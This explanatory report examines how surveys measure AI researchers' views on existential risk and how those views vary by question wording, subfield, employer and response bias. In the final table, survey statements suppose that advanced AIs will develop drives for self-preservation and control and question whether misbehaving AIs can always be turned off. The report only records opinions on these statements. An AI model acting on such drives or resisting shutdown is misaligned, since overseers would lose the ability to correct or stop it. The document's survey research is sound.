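# How views on AI risk differ across machine learning's research areas, employers and collaboration networks

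## What would a map of researchers' views on AI risk show, and what is it made from?

Machine learning programs acquire their abilities from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) uses machine learning, and researchers in the field disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI could become. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two ends of the range. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, treats it as effectively zero. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

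A map of researchers' views on AI risk would show how common each opinion is by research area, employer, career stage, country and circle of co-authors. It would show, for example, whether worried researchers are concentrated among people who study language models or spread evenly across the profession.

Several groups want such a map. Policy makers already cite what AI researchers think. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer pointed to more than 1,300 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. He would need a map to know whether those employees resemble researchers elsewhere. People who hope to change the profession's norms, its shared expectations about what members should do, need to know where they would find allies. Recruiters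 for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and in line with human intentions, want to know which research areas have sympathetic people who work on something else.

### Three things an attitude can be

"Concerned about AI risk" can describe an estimate of how likely serious harm is, a judgement of how much priority that harm deserves, or a preference about what anyone should do. A person can be concerned in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a researcher named Marta builds image-recognition systems at a university. She puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10%, but her greatest worry about AI is faked video, because it misleads people now and she can do something about it. She also opposes any government slowdown of AI development, because she expects it to hand the lead to less careful developers. Marta would count as concerned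 in a survey of probabilities, but not in a survey of top worries or among the signatories of a petition for a slowdown.

Researchers' actual answers to the three kinds of question are also only loosely related. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked all three kinds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. A slower pace of AI progress would have made 35% most optimistic, and a faster one 39%. Even if everyone who favoured a slower pace also wanted more safety research, about half of those who wanted the research did not favour slowing down. Respondents also rated a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced system may deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Although 54% called it very important or among the most important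 problems in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

The word "concern" is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Their data don't show which reason respondents had in mind. In Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and that somebody should study it.

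O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as forecasters, hide their uncertainty and leave no room for other ways of describing a risk. In June and July 2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers what one thing worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. The objection has some force, but their own question would miss Marta's 10%. Researchers can give existential risk a substantial probability and still rarely name it as their top worry.

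### Where a subfield begins and ends

Comparing research areas requires deciding which researchers belong to each. The four common methods produce different groupings. Suppose Marta has published a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, on keeping image classifiers accurate on pictures that differ from their training data.

If researchers are classified by where they publish, Marta is a general machine learning researcher. Grace and colleagues built their sample this way, inviting people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal. A list of venues is easy to compile and check, but the big conferences accept work on almost every topic, so publishing at one reveals little about what a person works on. Specialised venues are more informative, but work on their topics also appears elsewhere. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined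 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 254 that focused on race. Only 55% of these appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society, so a sample of ethics research drawn from those three alone would have missed nearly half of the papers on race.

On arXiv, an open online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review, Marta's work would probably be filed under computer vision (cs.CV). According to arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, the artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, excludes machine learning, vision, robotics and language, which each have their own category. The machine learning category, cs.LG, includes fairness, robustness and applications to other subjects. Computer ethics and technology policy belong under "Computers and Society", cs.CY, and computer science has no category for AI safety. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their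 sample from cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.CV and cs.CL (language). This brought in scientists from other disciplines who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, but left out papers filed only under cs.CY. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) finds AI work filed under other sciences by learning which terms mark the core AI categories and searching for them elsewhere.

A survey team can also ask respondents for their research area, but the answer depends on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked which area of AI a respondent had worked in for longest, whereas Field asked what best described the respondent's current work. If Marta moved to safety research next year after a decade in vision, Grace and colleagues would count her as a vision researcher and Field would count her as a safety researcher. Field's main options were academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher.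 These mix topic with employer, so a safety researcher at a university had to pick one option when two applied.

The remaining method sorts papers by the words in them. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) reviews how earlier studies identified AI papers. Some searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which misses papers that name only a specific technique. Others used long keyword lists, in which terms such as "big data" brought in papers from other fields. Recent studies also use a language model to check the matches. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 conference papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove false matches, which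 left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper could be pure safety, pure ethics (fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI) or mixed.

Silva and Oduro had a language model assign each paper to exactly one class, and they call the definitions they gave it their main design decision. Their safety class covers work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse or loss of control. Work on the robustness of narrow or deployed models has a separate class, which would probably include Marta's paper. It could well count as safety under Roytburg and Miller's scheme, because they list robustness to unfamiliar data among the founding problems of safety research. By Silva and Oduro's definition, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, but a broader definition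 would give different percentages.

### What the evidence observes

The map combines four kinds of evidence. Surveys record how respondents answer fixed questions. Interviews record the reasons a few people give when they can talk at length. Publication records show what researchers write about and with whom. Signed statements show who was willing to endorse a particular wording on a particular date.

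Each source makes up for weaknesses in another. Interviews can reveal disagreements that a tick-box question would hide. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured making companies more transparent, but they split over regulatory "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Interviews are less representative, however. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

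Statements, by contrast, have many names and almost no detail. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the signature list on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The copy has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous and 70 include a comment. The other signers gave no reasons or probabilities. The list also leaves out people who read the text and declined to sign, and people like Marta, who does not work at a frontier company.

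Publication records cover far more people than any survey, but they are the easiest source to over-interpret because they show researchers' topics and collaborators, not their beliefs. Someone may write about AI safety because a grant pays for it or because the mathematics is interesting. The label is also broad. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) found in *AI Safety for Everyone* that a significant portion of the papers they reviewed concerned safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage along the way. A researcher can spend a career keeping warehouse robots from hitting shelves and hold no view on human extinction, while another who is worried about AI risk may never publish on it.

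Collaboration data form a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. In a small example, Ana, Ben and Chloe write a paper on AI safety. Dev, Emil and Fay write one on fairness, and Chloe and Dev write one together.

```
Ana                 Emil
 | \               / |
 |  Chloe ----- Dev  |
 | /               \ |
Ben                 Fay
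```

Six of the graph's seven lines connect people in the same trio. Network researchers call a high share of such ties homophily. Ana can reach Fay in three steps, through Chloe and Dev. Without the one joint paper between the trios, no path would connect the two groups. In real networks, the lines also have weights, so two people with five joint papers count as closer than two with one.

A co-authorship network doesn't show whether Chloe and Dev agree about anything beyond their paper. Dev may only have supplied the statistics. Roytburg and Miller, who built a network of this kind from 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers each, describe co-authorship as a proxy for active collaboration and warn that dividing the topics differently could change their numbers. Adding survey answers to the network would be difficult because it requires names, and Grace and colleagues told the people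 they invited that they would anonymise the results. Opinions and working relationships are therefore mapped separately, and any claim that they match has to rest on an indirect comparison.

### How few people a subgroup can contain

Surveys reach thousands of researchers, but a map has to divide them by research area, employer and collaboration network, and the groups quickly become small. Sampling error arises because a different random sample from the same population would have given a somewhat different result. For a share *p* measured in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

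Suppose half of a subgroup of 20 people agree with a statement. The formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/20), or about 22 percentage points. The true share in that subgroup could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, a range that includes both a clear minority and a clear majority. With 1,000 people, the margin falls to about 3 points. Because the formula takes the square root of *n*, halving the margin requires four times as many people. Comparisons between subgroups are less certain than single figures because both figures have error. Between two subgroups of 20, a gap of less than about 31 points could be due to chance.

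Such numbers are common in this literature. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents, but they gave most questions to random subsets to keep the survey short. When they compared forecasts by time in the field and by citation count, the groups they plotted had 36 to 65 people. On a yes-or-no question, groups of that size would have margins of error of roughly 12 to 16 points. If such groups show "no significant difference", they may agree, or they may be too small to reveal a difference.

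Field's sample is a harder case because safety researchers made up only 9.3% of it, about ten people. Their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions. A group this small is enough to detect a very large gap but not a modest one. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The formula also assumes a random draw, and most of Field's safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their answers may describe that programme better than safety researchers at large. A larger sample does not correct skewed selection, non-response bias (people who reply differ in their views from those who do not) or framing effects (the wording of a question shifts the answers).

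## What do AI researchers as a whole say, and how much depends on the question?

Two large surveys of AI researchers asked different questions and produced very different figures on existential risk. In October 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In June and July 2024, 3.4% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

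The gap is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the 38% and less than 1 point for the 3.4%. The remaining explanations are the questions, how the second team sorted its answers, and who chose to reply.

Both sets of answers are also many months older than their publication dates. A journal published the first survey in October 2025, but AI Impacts, the Berkeley research organisation that ran it, had released results in January 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published their paper in March 2026, but Tech Brew (2025) had covered their results in April 2025.

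### How the two teams ran their surveys

Grace and colleagues looked for the email address of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022. They offered $50 for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders. They described the topic as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk.

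O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random selection of them to take their survey. They offered no payment and sent two reminders. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
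|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |
| Invitations | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 addresses |
| Finished the survey | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5%) |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question on extreme harm | How probable is it? | Is it your greatest worry? |

### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

Grace and colleagues asked about extreme harm in four ways. Every respondent first had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

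Each respondent also received one of three direct questions. The basic version asked how probable it was that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the basic version.

| Question | Respondents | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
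|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from any AI advance | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The team assigned the three direct questions at random, so differences between the answers come from the wording or from chance. Fewer people gave 10% to a catastrophe within 100 years than to one at any time, which makes sense because the first is less likely. But the question about losing control of AI drew the highest answers, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all the ways together. The 4-point gap between 47% and 51% could be chance, or naming a cause could make a catastrophe easier to imagine.

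The average also depends heavily on the question's format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the basic version, far above the median of 5% because a minority gave very high numbers. The mean for the long-run question was 9%, even though that question assumed HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, have raised the probability of disaster. A likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for each. The direct questions also covered severe disempowerment, which some people may not have counted as "extremely bad".

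The result also depends on the cut-off. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so raising the cut-off from 5% to 10% lowers the share by 20 percentage points.

Some researchers think the survey's questions push people towards alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected that the survey made respondents assume HLMI, which not every researcher expects. The long-run question does assume it, but the three direct questions don't, and they produced higher figures, so the assumption can't explain the large numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted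 it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One version of the question did name a broad mechanism, and the answers to it were no lower.

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of HLMI by given years, and the other half for the year in which the probability would reach a given level. Respondents who were given years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities put it 17 years away. The survey also asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should reach this point at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116.

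In a still more extreme result, which Grace and colleagues cite, an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI researchers who write "5%" may also mean something tiny. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), Katja Grace replies that someone who meant a minute probability and wanted to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect. Her first point deals well with rounding, but it is a weaker answer to the effect of examples, which may change people's idea of what a small risk is and not just how they write it down.

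Nobody in this dispute treats the answers as reliable forecasts. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of any one figure. O'Donovan and colleagues, who reject requests for probabilities altogether, note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace defends the survey in the *FAQ* by saying that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that the answers refute this. That defence holds even if every forecast is wrong, because it uses the numbers only as evidence of what researchers think.

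### From a probability to a greatest worry

The open-ended question at UCL was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Marta, from the previous section, would be counted in the 38% in the first survey but not in the 3.4% in the second.

Both surveys covered misinformation, so they can be roughly compared on it. Grace and colleagues had 1,345 people rate eleven scenarios, and the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked for one worry, 8.8% named misinformation, about a tenth of that share. The drop from 38% to 3.4% is about as steep. The comparison is loose, since 86% is a rating of concern and 38% is based on the probabilities people gave, but it suggests that asking for a single worry makes every worry look rare.

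About one in eleven of the people who gave existential risk a chance of at least 10% would name it as their greatest worry, if the two samples held the same views and everyone who named it also gave it at least 10%.

Both teams sometimes draw stronger conclusions than their question can support. O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% to indicate that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose harms come from the way people deploy it, and not as a potential superintelligence. But a person's greatest worry doesn't show which of these views they hold, as Marta's case illustrates. Grace and colleagues conclude that concern about existential risk is widespread in the field, although a person can give an outcome a 10% probability without being concerned about it. Respondents' ratings of the eleven scenarios are better evidence of concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system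 with badly set goals came seventh, behind misinformation, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous tools in the wrong hands and bias. Still, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The surveys have similar findings on everyday harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave respondents a list of possible negative effects to tick, the most common choices were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

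### What counts as naming existential risk

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted 3,718 free-text answers. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team used 51 and gave each answer up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

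Five codes could contain worries about advanced AI escaping human control or displacing people:

| Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Sum | 12.0% |

These five codes cover at most 12% of answers. The real share must be somewhat lower, because an answer with two of the codes counts twice in the sum. The four codes about the use of AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) overlap in the same way. Their shares add up to almost 27%, but together they cover nearly 25% of answers. Some answers under the five codes also have little to do with catastrophe. The team's example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", and its example for alignment, about leaving high-stakes decisions to AI, could describe systems already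 in use.

However, some people worried about catastrophe may have been counted in other categories. Malicious use was the largest category, at 10.6%, and Karanam found that few people who worried about misuse gave specific cases. A respondent who wrote only that criminals will abuse AI might have been thinking of email fraud or an engineered virus.

The ranking also depends on whether codes are merged. Existential risk alone comes sixteenth in the team's list, but combined with the other four codes it could come first, just ahead of malicious use. Anyone who merges those five codes should also merge the four about use, which form a group about twice as large. Whether both sets are merged or neither is, more researchers name what people will do with AI than what AI might do by itself.

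### Whether respondents expect AGI at all

Researchers who doubt that very capable AI is coming have little reason to worry about it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and let respondents decide what the term meant. It usually refers to AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In their sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

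Respondents' greatest worries differed by whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry of 5% of those who did and 1% of those who did not. Hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, was named by 2% of those who did and 10% of those who did not. The 5% and 1% appear to apply to existential risk and alignment separately, since the two categories together made up about 7% of all answers.

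However, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, according to Tech Brew, to see more benefits than risks. One explanation is that people have to take advanced AI seriously before they hope it will cure diseases or fear losing control of it. The survey shows only that the answers go together, so it can't confirm this explanation. People may also come to believe that AGI is inevitable because they are already excited or frightened by it.

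The split helps to explain why the two surveys give such different impressions. Grace and colleagues' long-run question required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, even if they doubted it. Respondents to the UCL question could answer from their own expectations, and half of the sample had not agreed that AGI is inevitable.

Answers about expectations can depend heavily on the question. In 2025 an AAAI panel published a smaller survey, of 475 researchers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the UCL result, because someone can believe that AGI is inevitable without believing that it is near or that current methods will produce it. In the same survey, 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

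### The researchers who did not answer

Most of the people the two teams invited never replied, and non-response bias could in principle be large enough to overturn every result so far. Suppose a share *r* of the invited researchers reply, and a share *p* of those who reply agree with a statement. The true share among everyone invited then lies between *r* × *p*, if none of the others agree, and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

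In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of the researchers invited responded, and 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If none of the nonrespondents would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is 0.15 × 0.38, or about 6%. If all of them would have, it is 0.06 + 0.85, or about 91%. O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers from 99,516 invitations, so the share of those invited who worry most about existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%.

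These limits hold whatever the non-respondents think, but the extremes are unrealistic. If, more plausibly, non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give the worst outcome a 10% or greater chance, the share among all invited researchers would be 22% instead of 38%. That would still be thousands of people.

A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions are related to whether they reply. That was true of at least one invited researcher, Dietterich, who read the questions and declined because he disliked their perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and people keen to have their voices heard would be more likely to answer. She also pointed out that the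 venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, which a higher response rate would not have fixed.

A public event at Harvard illustrates how much self-selection can affect answers. Before the discussion, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the basic extinction question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among Grace and colleagues' respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to the changed question and more than two years of AI progress. The audience was not a sample of AI researchers, so the result does not measure how much selection affected answers in 2023.

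To check for response bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. They then tested whether such characteristics were associated with different views. Most were not, and later sections cover those that were. This check can detect only bias associated with visible characteristics. It would miss a difference in response rates between people who were worried about AI and people of the same age, country and citation count who were not.

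They also checked whether people left after seeing the questions. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw an opinion question answered it. So few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. According to AI Impacts, human extinction first appeared on the third page, and by then half of the respondents had rated everyday risks such as misinformation. In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts likewise mentioned progress in AI but not danger, and asked for "best guesses".

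Recipients could still have guessed the survey's subject, because the invitations linked to earlier surveys and listed some of the team's names and affiliations. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but argues that there were too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the answer a safety researcher would be expected to choose. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median probability given for extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%.

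This is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for the shares of 38% to 51%, because many answers can cross the 10% line while the median stays at 5%. The median was higher, at 9%, among people who had thought a lot about the subject. If they were also more willing to respond, the survey overstates how many researchers give catastrophe a substantial chance, by an amount these checks don't measure.

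O'Donovan and colleagues made no comparable checks, although they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their stated response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited. Only 5.3% of those invited completed it, and the analysis includes 4.3% (4,260 people).

AI Impacts uses the last of these figures, rounded to 4%, when it compares the surveys. It also criticises the UCL team for excluding 20% of completed surveys, reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and selecting its population in a way that readers could not inspect. The March 2026 paper describes the arXiv categories and the random selection of authors, and explains that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This answers part of the criticism, but not the complaint about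 non-response. UCL had the larger sample, but Grace and colleagues have done far more to find out whom their sample represents.

### High risk and high benefit at once

Surveys that make people choose between optimism and pessimism can miss researchers who expect both great good and great harm. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. But people who said the two were balanced could expect little of either or a great deal of both.

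Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) tried to separate these cases in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, a survey of 2,352 AI scientists with a response rate of about 8%. They used latent profile analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Imagine that each scientist rates several risks and several benefits. The method assumes that the population is a mixture of *K* groups, each with its own typical ratings:

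*f*(*y*) = *π*₁*f*₁(*y*) + *π*₂*f*₂(*y*) + … + *π*ₖ*f*ₖ(*y*)

*y* is one person's set of ratings, *π*₁ is the share of people in the first group, and *f*₁ describes how ratings vary within that group. Software finds the shares and typical ratings that best fit the data, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Researchers usually repeat this with different numbers of groups, choose the version that fits well and makes sense, and name the groups themselves.

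As O’Donovan and colleagues report the results, Bao and colleagues found these profiles:

| Profile | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk, high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. The percentages depend on how many groups the analysts allowed and where the model set the boundaries between them, so 40.9% is less firm than a count of people who chose a particular answer. The risks were also broader than extinction.

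Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in the probabilities they collected. In their survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The survey also found that 55% of respondents thought concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research.

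UCL respondents had firmer views on how people develop AI today. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Only a quarter thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images.

### Changes since 2016

Grace and other researchers first ran the survey in 2016 with authors from NeurIPS and another major conference, ICML. AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 with authors from the same conferences and almost identical questions, then surveyed a wider pool of researchers in 2023.

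The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in all three rounds, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 probably did not cause the fall, since respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. A separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers from the same two conferences, with some altered questions, found a median of 2%. Differences of a few points between years may therefore reflect changes in the questionnaire as much as changes in researchers' opinions.

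By contrast, support for safety research grew. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The year by which respondents expected a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Although respondents in 2023 expected HLMI sooner, a smaller share of them gave disaster a chance of 10% or more. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

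## Do views differ between research areas?

Nobody appears to have asked researchers in vision, robotics, language and other areas the same question about catastrophic risk and published the answers by area. It is therefore still unknown whether, for example, vision researchers tend to see more danger than roboticists. The available evidence compares conferences, compares AI safety researchers with everyone else, or covers a single research area. Safety researchers are much more worried than their colleagues, as one would expect of people who chose that work.

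### Authors at six venues

Grace and colleagues report that researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML had similar opinions to those who published at the four venues added to their survey in 2023. Those venues were the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

The detailed figures behind this comparison are about timing, not risk. They compare when the two groups expected AI to have a 50% chance of reaching each of 38 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The gap was under seven months for 35 of the milestones, and about three months for HLMI. The largest gap, a little over six years, was for the automation of every occupation, which respondents as a whole put 93 years away. People who agree on when HLMI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will be safe.

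As noted in the previous section, NeurIPS and ICML authors had similar views to the full sample. This is only weak evidence that they agreed with the other authors, because they made up 58% of the sample themselves. Suppose 45% of them gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, compared with 35% of the other authors. The figure for the full sample would be 0.58 × 45 + 0.42 × 35, or about 41%. The NeurIPS and ICML authors would be only about 4 percentage points above the full sample, despite being 10 points above the other authors.

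Venues are a poor guide to research areas, and more than a quarter of the NeurIPS and ICML authors had also published at one of the added venues. Grace and colleagues used respondents' answers about their own area to study the speed of progress. 60% said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. They did not break down views on risk by area, but their anonymised data are online, so someone else could try to.

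They did break down views on risk by how much thought respondents had given to smarter-than-human machines. Besides the medians of 9% and 5% from the previous section, they report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it.

The more dramatic figures are almost certainly a mistake. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the same paper reports it as 5%. The figures also conflict with the overall result, in which only about 1,030 of 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more. They imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups answered above 10%, which would leave about 30 among the other 970 respondents, or 3%, a far smaller share than in either group. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use.

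### Safety researchers and everyone else

Field compared safety researchers directly with other people in AI. The survey went to about 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the members of a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also funded the study. About 10% of those invited replied, probably in 2024.

Only 86 of the 111 respondents seem to have stated their occupation, which makes the groups even smaller. Field's percentages for each occupation exactly fit 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The remaining 25 presumably left before the question about their work, since only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

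Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings before respondents read anything about AI safety:

| Statement | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
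| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
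| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Safety researchers differed most from the others on whether people overstate the risks and whether an off switch would always work. They also thought AGI was closer. The groups were less than half a point apart on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. All three groups disagreed that safety work wastes time, and the people in industry disagreed most. All three also leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

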